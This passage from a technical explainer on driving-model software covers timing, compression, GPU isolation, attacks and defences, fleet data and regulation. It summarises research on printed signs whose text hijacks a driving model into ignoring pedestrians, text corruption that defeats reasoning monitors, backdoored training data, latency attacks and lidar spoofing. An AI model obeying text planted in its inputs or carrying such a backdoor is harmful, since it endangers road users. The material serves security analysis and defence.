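where τ is the deadline and κ is a safety margin. Suppose a setting takes 100 ms on an idle computer, and recent runs have been 1.2 times slower than normal with a variation of 0.05. With κ = 2, SlackDrive allows 130 ms for the next run. A margin that guaranteed at most 1% late runs, whatever the distribution of delays, would need κ to be about 10, which gives 170 ms, and the guarantee would hold only if μ and σ were exactly right. Pei and colleagues tune κ on recorded running times. That permits more computation but gives up the guarantee.

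The tests covered 4,966 scenes with a fluctuating computer load, and any plan that missed the deadline scored zero. With a deadline of 180 ms, the full model scored 0 because every plan was late, while the best fixed setting scored 81.1 and SlackDrive 83.3. With 340 ms, the full model scored 52.2, the best fixed method 86.2 and SlackDrive 87.8. The paper gives two different pairs of scores for a deadline of 130 ms, so its headline gain of 21.7% at that deadline is hard to rely on. When delays came as random spikes, SlackDrive did worse than the best fixed setting, because recent runs did not help predict the next delay.

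Less computation can also mean worse driving. In 1,052 scenes, the setting that used the least computation led to a collision, while one with about three times as many tokens avoided it. Hu and colleagues, who ran the two models in the test vehicle, observed that GPU use rose when emergency functions or demanding perception software became active. The driving model could therefore have the least time on a crowded street, where it needs the most. An adjustable model also requires engineers to test several settings instead of one.

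### The compressed model is a different model

Developers also shrink the model, mainly in three ways. Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits, so the computer has less data to fetch from memory. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. Pruning removes weights, layers or, in many driving models, image tokens that seem to contribute little. Distillation trains a small student model, like the ones in Waymo's cars, to imitate a larger one.

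FlashDrive uses 4-bit weights and 8-bit intermediate results in the language model. This accounts for the final reduction in running time, from 176 to 151 ms, and together with the other changes it reduced the memory needed from 31.6 to 18.3 gigabytes. Li and colleagues kept the part that computes the trajectory at 16 bits because it is the most sensitive to rounding errors.

MLPerf Automotive allows submitters to quantise a model after training if it keeps enough of its original accuracy. The minimum is 99.9% for SSD and DeepLabv3+. It is 99% for BEVFormer and UniAD because existing versions that mix 8-bit and 16-bit numbers fell short of 99.9%.

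A 1% loss from compression may not affect all pedestrians equally. Suppose a network finds 9,900 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test, and its compressed version finds 1% fewer, so it misses 99 more. If the test includes 100 wheelchair users, the compressed network could miss nearly all of them and still meet a 1% limit on lost detections. The extra misses could plausibly be concentrated in rare cases, because developers usually choose what to cut by its effect on typical images, and a student model has few rare examples to learn from. MLCommons plans to add accuracy measures for rare and difficult objects.

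The choice of which part to retrain can also have a large effect. When Li and colleagues tried to repair the error from reused results by retraining the language model instead of the trajectory part, the average error rose to 4.69 metres, more than twice the error without any repair.

The program changes once more when developers prepare it for a particular chip. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, describe the usual procedure for small NVIDIA computers, where a tool merges layers and selects the fastest routines for the exact hardware. Engineers therefore have to run their safety tests on the compressed, converted model, using the car's own chip. Tests of the original model in a data centre show what the design can do, but the converted model may miss pedestrians at a different rate.

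### Why the same model takes different times

To check that a task will meet a hard deadline, engineers want its worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long it can take on given hardware. In a conventional program, they can look for the longest path through the code and assume the slowest memory access at every step. This method suits a simple neural network well because the network does nearly the same arithmetic for every image.

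Timing is less predictable for a model that reasons in words, because the length of the text varies. FlashDrive speeds up writing by having a small model propose tokens for the large model to accept or reject, which widens the gap between typical and worst runs. If the large model rejected every proposed token but the first, writing would take at least as long as it did without the small model. The total time before quantisation would rise from 176 ms to about 290 ms, which exceeds the 250 ms in the example budget. Developers can cap the number of tokens, but then they have to decide what the car does when the cap cuts the reasoning short. An attacker might also craft images that make a model slower.

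The hardware also makes timing vary. GPU makers disclose only part of how their chips schedule work, and programs on the same GPU compete for its compute units, caches and memory. *DARIS* (Babaei, 2025) notes that worst-case timing estimates become overly conservative when several networks share a GPU. A computer sized for such estimates would be idle most of the time. Running one network at a time makes timing predictable but wastes capacity, because a single small network rarely keeps a GPU busy.

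The DARIS scheduler uses the longest time each part of a network took in its most recent runs, instead of a worst-case time. This estimate adapts quickly, but the next run can exceed it, so the method suits soft deadlines. In tests with more work than the GPU could handle, no high-priority task missed its deadline. Low-priority tasks missed under 2% of their deadlines in the better configurations and up to 25% in the worst. The high-priority result is good evidence that priorities work, but it does not establish the upper bound on timing that braking needs.

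### Isolation and its price

ISO 26262 requires freedom from interference, including in timing, so a passenger's question to the voice assistant must not delay the brakes. This is a practical problem, because MLPerf Automotive includes a language model with eight billion weights for such an assistant.

Engineers can divide a GPU so that each program has its own compute units. This reduces throughput, because one program can no longer use units that another leaves idle. On a desktop GPU, Babaei measured 498 runs a second for ResNet50, a common image network, when programs could share units, and 374, about a quarter fewer, when each had its own.

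Martín and colleagues measured how much a single network slows down when it can use only part of the GPU on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer with eight compute units. They looked for the highest rate at which the network finished every one of several thousand runs on time. For ConvNeXt Base, a medium-sized image network, that rate was 58 runs a second with the whole GPU and 35 with half of it. Two halves would together complete more runs per second than the undivided GPU, but each run takes longer, about 29 ms instead of 17.

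The division did not even isolate the two halves. When both were busy, the computer approached its 20-watt power limit and cut its clock speed by about half, so programs on both sides missed their deadlines. On the larger Orin AGX, which has more spare power, the same division worked almost perfectly at a fixed clock speed. Heat may impose a similar limit on a computer in a car parked in the summer sun. Engineers who need a reliable bound on running time therefore have to choose a clock speed that the chip can sustain in the worst conditions, even though programs will run more slowly the rest of the time.

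This kind of division, which NVIDIA calls Green Contexts, separates compute units but not memory, so a program that moves a lot of data can still slow another. A stricter method, MIG, also divides the memory. On an A100 data-centre GPU, it kept late runs close to zero for medium-sized networks, although a few occurred with the largest networks at high rates. The two Jetson Orin computers do not support MIG. Engineers also cannot resize MIG partitions after creating them.

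### Taking the CPU out of the loop

Even a GPU with only one job can be late, because it normally waits for instructions from the CPU. For every image, the CPU detects that data has arrived, starts the GPU, waits for the result and passes it on. The CPU usually runs Linux, which may delay these steps while it handles a disk or another program. Some operating systems are designed for strict deadlines, but *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one commercial system among them supports NVIDIA's GPU software, and only a safety-certified subset of it.

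The NVIDIA researchers measured how much harm this can do by running five image networks 50,000 times each while other programs on the same machine used the disk and memory heavily. They had reserved a CPU core for the task, which is good practice. For four networks, the jitter (the difference between the slowest and fastest runs) was between 1 and 2.2 ms. For the fifth it was 98 ms, although the median run took only 0.83 ms. A test of average speed would not have revealed the problem. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in 98 ms.

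In GPU-resident execution, the CPU sets up the whole task once and is not involved after that. A small program on the GPU repeatedly checks for a new image and, when one has arrived, runs the network and sends the result on. With the same background load, jitter for the five networks fell to between 0.009 and 0.086 ms.

Sinha and colleagues also tried the method on a chain from a camera to a screen. The longest delay from light to display fell from 18.8 to 13.4 ms, and jitter fell from 4.83 to 0.66 ms. This chain only corrected and displayed the images and ran no neural network. A car at 50 km/h travels about 6 centimetres in the 4 ms of jitter saved, so for a car the main benefit is avoiding rare stalls like the 98 ms one.

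The method does not shorten the network's computation. An image that arrives just after a check may have to wait for a complete run before the GPU checks again, the same wait that made the 151 ms model too late in the example. The sequence of operations, the memory layout and the clock speed also have to stay fixed, so the method suits a detector better than a model whose reasoning varies in length.

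Shared caches and memory remain outside its control. Running five tasks on separate parts of one GPU, instead of a single task, made the slowest runs slower even without the CPU's involvement. With ten tasks, the longest delay was 0.40 ms, compared with 1.85 ms when the CPU was in charge. These are measured maxima for small matrix calculations, and a network that reads gigabytes of weights for every image would use far more memory bandwidth. A proven bound on such a network's delay would require hardware that reserves cache and memory bandwidth for it, as MIG does on the A100.

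## Attacks on learned driving software and the cost of defence

An attacker can deliberately slow a driving model, as other programs can by accident, or make it miss a pedestrian it would normally detect. Test mileage offers little protection against either attack, because ordinary traffic rarely contains the inputs an attacker would choose.

### The threat analysis that carmakers must do

The current text of *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets two main conditions for approval. First, the manufacturer must have a certified cybersecurity management system, with processes for finding and treating risks, testing the result and responding to new attacks. These processes must run from development until the last car of that type is off the road, and the certificate lasts at most three years. Second, the manufacturer must carry out an exhaustive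 risk assessment for each vehicle type and protect it in proportion to the risks. The authority tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, and the manufacturer must report on new attacks at least once a year. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the security vendor VicOne.

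An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, including forged messages from other vehicles, malicious messages on the car's internal network, theft of software and tampering with sensors. It does not list adversarial examples (inputs deliberately altered to make a model err) or poisoned training data. Manufacturers must still assess "any other relevant risk", so the omission doesn't exempt them, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of the manufacturer and the authority.

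Many manufacturers do this assessment with ISO/SAE 21434. The standard defines risk as a combination of impact and attack feasibility and does not prescribe particular technologies, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*. Engineers list what needs protection, such as camera images, the network's weights and the brake command. They then describe the damage an attack could do and rate it as severe, major, moderate or negligible. UL Solutions' *Threat analyses and risk assessment in practice* lists four kinds of damage: safety, financial, operational and privacy. The safety rating comes from the severity scale in ISO 26262, as *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) notes, so failing to brake for a pedestrian at 50 km/h is severe.

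Finally, the engineers work out how an attacker could cause the damage and how much effort each route would take. For the pedestrian, the result might look like this, with ratings chosen for illustration:

| Attack route | What the attacker needs | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| A printed pattern hides the pedestrian from the camera | A printer, and a copy of the model or a similar one | Medium |
| Laser light hides the pedestrian from the lidar | Special equipment and skill, close to the road | Low |
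| Tampered training data makes the network miss certain pedestrians | Access to the data or to a supplier | Low |
| False messages inside the car cancel the braking | A way into the car's network | Low |
| An altered input delays the result until it is useless | Detailed knowledge of the software | Very low |

The cybersecurity standard rates attack feasibility instead of exposure, which ISO 26262 uses, because nobody can measure how often a future attacker will strike. Roettgermann, Blossey and Schuelting (2025), who assess companies against the cybersecurity standard, note that it recommends methods for rating impact and feasibility but does not require them. Two competent teams could therefore rate the same attack differently.

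### Altered objects in the scene

An attacker with a copy of a network can calculate which small changes to an image would increase its error most. Making these changes on a printed sign is harder than making them in a digital image, because the printed pattern has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system.

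Attacks succeeded less often in later tests on production cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested published attacks on four cars. Of 30 combinations of attack and car function, 28 had no effect. The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers. This average means that the other two combinations worked every time, so the danger varies greatly between systems.

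Part of the difference arises because the researchers could not inspect the cars' models and had to rely on patterns made for other models. A commercial system also typically stores a sign after detecting it, so a pattern meant to hide the sign must work in every image. Suppose a pattern hides a sign in 90% of images, and the car takes 20 usable images as it approaches. If the images are independent, the sign stays hidden in all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Storing signs makes fake ones more effective, because a single detection is enough. Under the same assumptions, a fake sign that is detected in only 10% of images has an 88% chance of being detected at least once.

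Consecutive images are not independent, so hiding a sign is easier than this calculation suggests. Memory also helps less in an emergency, because a pedestrian who appears 20 metres ahead may be visible in only three images before the car must brake. A pattern that works in 90% of images would hide the pedestrian in all three 73% of the time.

Trackers and planners also tolerate brief errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks that made more than 70% of detections fail did not affect the complete driving system. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that an attack may have to fool the detector more than 98% of the time to change the tracker's output.

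An end-to-end model may have no separate tracker to correct such errors. In *Off the Rails* (2026), one end-to-end planner came dangerously close to a collision in 4.9% of scenes without a patch in the camera's view and in 22.8% with one. The patch mostly caused frontal collisions and never made the car leave the road or drive the wrong way. The test used recorded scenes, which gave the planner little chance to recover as the car moved closer.

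Models that process language can mistake written text for an instruction. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports a study in which signs with carefully chosen text made a driving system ignore pedestrians in 81.8% of cases. The researchers used simulations and a miniature robotic car, according to The Drive's *Research shows how self driving AI can be hijacked* (2026). Preventing the model from reading signs would be a poor remedy, because it must still recognise a notice that a road is closed.

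Attackers can also target a car through typed or spoken instructions. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) corrupted the text input of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models with spelling errors and scrambled words. In 50 simulated scenes, up to 72% of the attacks pushed the car off its reference path by more than a set threshold, though not necessarily into a crash. The corruption was random in these tests, so a faulty speech recogniser could cause similar errors without an attacker. Changes in the models' written reasoning were only weakly related to changes in the trajectory, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would miss many dangerous plans. Cleaning up the text with simple rules removed much of the problem.

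These 2026 results show that newer models have new weaknesses, but they do not show how often an attack would succeed against a production car. Even *Beyond Crash* (2026), which physically tested an attack meant to lead a car along a route the attacker chose, used a small model car indoors.

### False sensor signals

A lidar finds the distance d to an object from the time t that a laser pulse takes to return:

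d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light. A basic receiver can't distinguish its own echo from light that someone else sends at the right wavelength. An attacker can therefore add objects that don't exist or drown out the echoes of real ones. In the second case the measured points become almost random, and *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that they then contain too little structure for software to recover the scene from them.

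Early demonstrations of lidar spoofing worked only at short range, on vehicles that were stationary or moving at up to 5 km/h. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (from the same 2025 conference as the traffic-sign study), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked the lidar of a car from the roadside as it travelled at 60 km/h. Starting from up to 110 metres away, they removed objects from its lidar data with at least 96% success until the car was 20 metres away. At 60 km/h the car needs 17.4 metres to stop, which leaves about 0.16 seconds to detect the object and apply the brakes fully. In the earlier example, building up brake pressure alone takes longer than that. In another test, a vehicle running Autoware crashed into a mock car that it had failed to detect.

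This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most attacks on cameras, and a careful team would now raise its feasibility rating for laser attacks even though its own car has not changed. The attack still needs specialised equipment, and a car that also uses cameras might detect the object anyway.

Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or add a "fingerprint" to recognise their own pulses. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which describes an attack on how a car finds its position, acknowledges that these features may limit the attack's effect. But Sato and colleagues designed an attack that worked against fingerprinting until the car was 40 metres away. A more elaborate fingerprint needs more pulses, and doubling the number of pulses doubles the average laser power. The lidar may then exceed the safe limit for human eyes, or have to use weaker pulses and lose range. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with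 Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) proposes a chip that changes its pulses unpredictably for every measurement.

A car that detects every pedestrian can still misjudge its own position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in real-world tests of three common lidar-based positioning methods.

False information can also arrive by radio from another vehicle. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) describes a simulation in which a stationary car reported a false speed. The car behind used the report to set its own speed, accelerated from almost zero and hit the stationary car at 24 km/h. A valid digital signature would have confirmed who sent the report, but not that the reported speed was correct.

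Shared sensor data is most useful for detecting people the car can't see itself, such as a pedestrian between parked vehicles. A car that ignored data from other cars whenever it couldn't confirm it locally would lose this benefit. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes a check that adds less than 5 ms on a server and makes attacks less successful, but doesn't stop them all. Using special hardware to prove that the other car's software is intact would take too long for real-time communication.

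### Poisoned data and stolen models

Data poisoning is tampering with training data to make the trained model misbehave. The most worrying form is a backdoor, which makes the model fail only when a chosen trigger is present. A network could detect pedestrians normally in every test but miss anyone standing beside a particular symbol. More testing doesn't help unless the test data contains the trigger, which only the attacker knows. Code review won't find the backdoor either, because it is in the model's weights.

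Searching fleet data for rare events could make poisoning easier. Waymo's search for long-tail scenes kept 0.03% of the miles. At that rate, a million recordings would yield 300 for training. If ten staged recordings looked unusual enough to pass the filter, they would make up 0.001% of the uploads but about 3% of the selected recordings. Human reviewers might catch them, but a staged scene can look harmless.

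There is still little published evidence on backdoors in driving models. Teymoorianfard and colleagues cite a backdoor attack on VLA models, but note that most research on such models' weaknesses concerns robots that handle objects. Other experiments have used poisoning to waste computation. In one experiment, described in a survey by Gu and colleagues, an attacker who controlled 5–15% of training updates increased energy use by up to 57% on a simulated chip. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original, so a manufacturer that checked only accuracy could easily have missed the attack.

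Theft of the model makes several other attacks easier. With a copy of the weights, an attacker can prepare a pattern in private and test it as often as necessary before approaching a car. Regulation 155 therefore treats extraction of proprietary software as a threat and requires access controls. Encrypting the stored weights adds little computation while the car is driving, since the computer can decrypt them once at start-up, but they then remain unencrypted in memory. An attacker can also buy a car and study it for years.

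The low success rates of attacks on production cars suggest that keeping models secret provides some protection. But secrecy also prevents independent researchers from examining the models, so a manufacturer that relies on it needs to give trusted outsiders access.

### Inputs that make the car late

Latency attacks are meant to delay a correct answer until it is too late. They target steps whose running time depends on what the image contains. Many older detectors produce several overlapping boxes for each object and then compare the boxes in pairs to delete duplicates. Increasing the number of boxes from 100 to 1,000 raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 499,500. An attacker can therefore slow this step by altering an image so that it produces many false boxes, even if the detector still finds a real pedestrian in it.

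Some newer detectors avoid the step and take nearly the same time for every image. The tracker can still slow down, because it has to match each new detection to the objects it already follows. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a Jetson AGX Orin. With barely visible changes to the image, a common tracker and its detector together took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long as normal and met every 33 ms deadline. With changes four times as large, another tracker's pipeline took 13.54 times as long and missed every deadline. The slowest 1% of its runs took at least 109 ms, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.5 metres.

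The larger changes were a stress test. The attacker needed to know the model and alter pixels on their way from the camera to the detector. Someone with that much access might have easier ways to cause a crash.

The survey by Gu and colleagues describes SlowTrack, an attack tested on complete systems in simulation. It slowed camera perception by an average factor of 28.4 and caused crashes in about 95% of simulated runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. But the survey also reports EVADE, a broad re-evaluation of four attacks on the step that removes duplicate detections. These attacks did not transfer between versions or sizes of the detector, and each of three defences removed their effect on the number of final detections. EVADE also calculates that an attacker could not create enough boxes to exceed a time budget of 100 to 500 ms if the step ran on a graphics processor. None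 of the perception attacks that the survey compares had a full test on the road.

Attackers might also delay models that write out their reasoning by making that reasoning longer, but attempts to do this to Alpamayo in the *ReasonBreak* tests had only modest success. A model that wrote more freely could be easier to delay.

### What the defences cost

Each defence uses up something that the car or its developers need for other purposes.

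| Defence | Effect on accuracy | Extra data or training | Extra latency while driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Usually some loss on ordinary images | Much more computation, often more data | None |
| Checking inputs for anomalies | Some real pedestrians rejected | Examples of normal and attacked inputs | One more program to run on each image |
| Limiting the number of detections | Real objects may be discarded | None | Very little |
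| Cross-checking sensors | Fewer misses or fewer false alarms, depending on the rule | Synchronised recordings from each sensor | Waiting for the slower sensor |
| Tracking data provenance | Rare scenes lost if their origin is unclear | Records for every recording and label | None |

In adversarial training, developers repeatedly search for input changes that cause the model to make mistakes, then train it to answer correctly despite them. If each search takes ten steps, training needs roughly 11 times as much computation, which is a heavy burden for a model trained on thousands of hours of driving. The resulting model mainly resists the kinds of change that its developers tried. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) applies the method to latency attacks by training detectors to resist floods of false objects.

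An input check can run beside the main model, so it adds little delay if the computer has capacity to spare. Its errors are a bigger problem. SMIRK's anomaly detector, for example, reduced false detections but made the system miss more pedestrians. At 15 images a second, a check that wrongly rejects one image in 1,000 would raise 54 false alarms an hour. Waiting for three alarms in a row would prevent most of these, but it would add 133 ms, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.9 metres.

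Attackers can also adapt to a check. *AD²* (2026) presents a detector for false signals that an attacker injects into a camera with sound or electromagnetic waves. The paper assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and leaves real-time use for future work.

Limiting the number of detections per image helps the software meet its deadline but can discard real objects, such as pedestrians. With a limit of ten, Gu and colleagues reduced the slowdown in a TrackFlood test to 1.01 times the normal running time. But one detector, which normally produced about 23 detections per image, then kept only 42% of them. Some of the lost detections were probably duplicates or errors, but the researchers did not check which were correct. For a detector that normally produced six detections per image, the same limit kept 95% of them but reduced the slowdown only from 1.17 to 1.10 times the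 normal running time. An attacker who knew the limit might also create false objects that ranked above the real ones.

Cross-checking sensors involves a similar choice. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians and each report a false one in 0.1% of scenes, and their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor detects someone, it misses 0.01% of pedestrians but has false alarms in about 0.2% of scenes. If it waits until both agree, false alarms almost disappear, but it misses about 2% of pedestrians. An attacker who can alter one sensor's data can make the car brake under the first rule by adding a false pedestrian, or prevent it from braking under the second by erasing a real one. In a city, braking on either signal is usually safer, provided that the car behind has room to stop.

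Data provenance means recording where each piece of training data came from and who has changed it. These records let developers remove all the data from a supplier they no longer trust and retrain. Digital signatures can show that nobody altered a recording after the car saved it, but they don't help if someone staged the scene that the camera recorded. Strict rules about origin could also exclude other drivers' recordings of rare events, which are some of the most valuable.

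### Authenticating a brake command

An attacker who gets into the car's internal network can bypass the driving model and send messages directly to the brakes. Classic CAN, a network used in cars for decades, does not by itself show which device sent a message. Engineers can add an authentication field, which the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The field usually also includes part of a counter, so the receiver can reject a replayed message.

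A classic CAN message holds at most 8 bytes of data. A 4-byte authentication field takes up half of that, so 8 bytes of data need two messages instead of one. A full message occupies up to 135 bits on the wire, or 0.27 ms at the common speed of 500,000 bits per second. A network carrying 1,500 full messages a second is busy about 40% of the time. Authenticating all of them this way raises the share to about 81%.

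The brake command is barely delayed, because CAN sends the most urgent message first. One extra message holds it up by about 0.27 ms, in which the car travels 4 millimetres. A less urgent message with 20 full messages ahead of it waits 10.8 ms instead of 5.4 ms, and a network that is 81% busy has little room for new functions or bursts of traffic. Engineers can save space by shortening the authentication field, but an attacker is then more likely to guess a valid value.

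The receiver also needs a rule for messages that fail the check. Accepting them would make the authentication useless, but ignoring them could mean losing a genuine brake command because the sender's and receiver's counters no longer match after a restart. Regulation 155 requires cars to verify messages from outside and diagnostic messages, but for malicious messages on the internal network it says only that measures to detect them "should be considered".

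Newer networks remove most of the capacity problem. CAN FD, a faster version of CAN, holds up to 64 bytes per message, so 8 bytes of data and a 4-byte authentication code fit into a single 12-byte message. In a full 64-byte message, the code takes only about 6% of the space. Automotive Ethernet carries up to 1,500 bytes in a standard message at 100 million bits per second or more, which leaves room for a 16-byte code that is far harder to guess. The sender and receiver still have to calculate and check the codes. Many cars also keep classic CAN for some components. On those connections, engineers can authenticate the messages that steer or brake the car but not those that open a window.

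## Collecting fleet data and updating the model

The wireless link that can let attackers into a car also carries recordings out and new software in. Suppose a driver brakes hard for a pedestrian under an umbrella whom the car detected late. Hard braking is a common trigger for recording, so the car saves 20 seconds of sensor data from around that moment. Developers can also set triggers for when the driver takes over from the system, when camera and radar data conflict, or when a new model running in the background would have driven differently. They can also send the fleet a request for specific scenes, such as umbrellas at dusk.

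Motional, a robotaxi developer, says it mines its fleet data for rare cases, labels them with software and by hand, then retrains its models and evaluates them at scale. Its examples include racing trikes and pedestrians in feather costumes on the Las Vegas Strip.

Labelling is slow. Eight cameras at 15 images a second produce 2,400 images in 20 seconds, and a person who spent a minute on each would need 40 hours. The University of York's *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)* calls it impractical to annotate every sensor sample for every task. Developers therefore let a large model in the data centre propose labels, which people check. This model can label an image using later ones, which the car did not yet have. If the umbrella tilts back after three seconds and shows a face, the model can label the earlier images correctly.

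The developers add the clip to the training data, then retrain and test the network. They compress it, convert it for the car's chip, test it again and send it to the cars, usually starting with a small part of the fleet.

An updated model may not suit every car. Porsche's *AI Delta Learning* (2021) explains that replacing two-megapixel cameras with eight-megapixel ones, or moving a camera slightly, could require complete retraining with millions of new images. A manufacturer with three generations of cameras on the road may have to train and test three versions of each update.

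### Why cars must select what they send

An eight-megapixel camera that stores 12 bits per pixel and takes 15 images a second produces 180 megabytes a second. Eight such cameras produce 1.44 gigabytes a second, or 5.2 terabytes an hour, not counting lidar or radar data. Uploading one hour of this camera data would take 24 days over a mobile connection that sustains 20 megabits a second.

Video compression might shrink the data a hundredfold, though it also removes fine detail that would be available to the network in the car. An hour of driving would still take almost six hours to upload. A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would send about 21 billion GB annually, and someone would have to pay to transmit and store it.

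A compressed 20-second clip is about 290 MB. If the manufacturer pays for 1 GB per car each month, each car can send three clips, or one minute out of roughly 2,000 minutes of driving. Robotaxis can send much more because they return to a depot where they can transfer data by cable. But even at ten gigabits a second, an hour of uncompressed camera data takes more than an hour to transfer.

Triggers that rely on the detector tend not to save encounters with the pedestrians it misses. Suppose one pedestrian in 200 carries an umbrella, and the car saves one in 50 encounters with these pedestrians but one in five encounters with the others. Only about one in 2,000 saved encounters will then include an umbrella.

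A random sample avoids this bias but finds few rare events. If a million cars each sent one random clip a month, the manufacturer would receive about 5,600 hours of driving. If the cars averaged 30 km/h and a pedestrian stepped out once every 10,000 km, those hours would contain about 17 such encounters, probably none involving an umbrella. It makes sense for a manufacturer to collect both kinds of clip and use the random ones to check how common the selected situations are.

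Without a supervising driver, a car loses one of the best triggers for collecting data. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian the system missed marks the failure immediately, but a driverless car that passes close to the same pedestrian may record an uneventful trip. The fleet data also has gaps where customers refuse to share data or mobile coverage is poor.

### Where the recordings may go

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a recording that shows an identifiable pedestrian or a number plate is personal data, and a company needs a legal ground to use it. Companies cannot get consent from people who step into the road before recording them, so they tend to rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their purpose against those people's privacy. They must also keep no more data than the purpose requires, which is hard to judge when they are searching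 for failures that nobody has thought of. Blurring faces reduces the intrusion, but it also hides whether a pedestrian is looking at the car.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets a manufacturer use non-personal data from a customer's car only under a contract with the customer. To send personal data out of the European Economic Area, a company needs either an EU decision that the destination protects the data adequately or another safeguard, such as standard contractual clauses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that AI training can be a legitimate interest.

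China's rules on automotive data, in force since October 2021, are stricter about where data is stored. They class video from outside the car that shows faces or number plates as "important data", along with data about sensitive places such as military areas. Companies must store important data in China and pass a government security assessment before sending any abroad. China relaxed its general rules on exporting personal information in March 2024 but kept the assessment for important data. It also treats recording road images with coordinates as surveying, which foreign companies may do only with a licensed Chinese partner.

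US rules restrict who supplies the technology as well as where data goes. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bans the sale of connected cars that contain certain software from companies under Chinese or Russian control or jurisdiction. It covers software for automated driving and external communications from model year 2027, and communications hardware from model year 2030. A separate Justice Department rule, in effect since April 2025, restricts the transfer of large sets of sensitive data to China and several other countries. Precise locations from more than 1,000 US devices count as a large set.

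Together these rules can prevent a company from training on its own recordings. Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let Tesla take training video out of the country and that the US government would not let it train in China. Tesla had instead used publicly available internet videos of Chinese streets.

*AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, recommends that authorities or approved third parties be able to check how companies acquire and process their data. It also recommends keeping training data in a form that lets people find bias, errors and tampering, which will be harder for a company that deletes recordings quickly to protect pedestrians' privacy.

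### Training without collecting the recordings

Federated learning leaves the recordings in the cars. A server sends every participating car the current model, each car trains it on local data, and the server averages the resulting weights:

w = Σ (nₖ/n) wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of weights from car k, nₖ is the number of examples that car used, and n is the total number of examples. The server sends the average back and the process repeats.

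*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2017) introduced this form of averaging. In one test, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. Training longer on each device between exchanges reduced the number of exchanges needed by a factor of 35 when every device held a random mix of digits, but only by a factor of 2.8 when most devices held just two different digits. Cars in Oslo and Seville also hold very different data, so the smaller reduction is the better guide, although recognising digits is far easier than driving.

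Sending a model can use as much data as sending video. The largest model in Waymo's scaling study had 118 million weights. At 16 bits each, one copy takes 236 MB, almost as much as a 20-second clip, and training needs many exchanges. A model with ten billion weights takes 20 GB, which would occupy a 20-megabit-per-second connection for more than two hours per exchange. Developers can reduce the amount of data sent by training only a small part of the model in the car.

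The weights can also reveal the recordings. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) reconstructed training images from the weight changes a device would send, and found that averaging over several images did not reliably prevent this. The EU's data protection authorities concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so European data protection law may still apply to what the car sends.

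Secure aggregation gives partial protection by encrypting the cars' contributions so that the server can recover only their sum. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) developed a practical version and calculated that it roughly doubles the data sent with 16,384 participants. But it also makes the model easier to poison, because the server cannot inspect a single car's contribution. Adding random noise protects individuals further but makes the model less accurate on rare cases. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found that such noise reduced accuracy most for under-represented groups, which in driving data would include wheelchair users.

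The lack of labels is a more basic obstacle. A car can learn to imitate its driver without labels, because the recorded path shows what the driver did, but it cannot learn to detect a pedestrian it missed unless someone labels that pedestrian. In federated learning, nobody at the manufacturer can see the recording to label it. Nobody can check whether the data is complete either, even though the data largely replaces a written specification. Federated learning is therefore better suited to tasks such as adapting to a driver's voice than to emergency braking.

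### UN Regulation 156

No matter how a manufacturer retrains a model, it must release the revalidated version as a controlled update under Regulation 156, according to the UN document on AI that GlobalAutoRegs summarises.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including a change of configuration parameters. New model weights therefore count as an update even if the code stays the same.

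The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. Under these procedures, it must identify every software version and the hardware it runs on, provide checksums that reveal any alteration, and find other systems that depend on the updated one. The certificate lasts at most three years. *Software updates*, a guide from the Dutch approval authority RDW, explains that the authority keeps checking compliance during that time and can withdraw the certificate early. Existing vehicle type approvals remain valid if the certificate expires.

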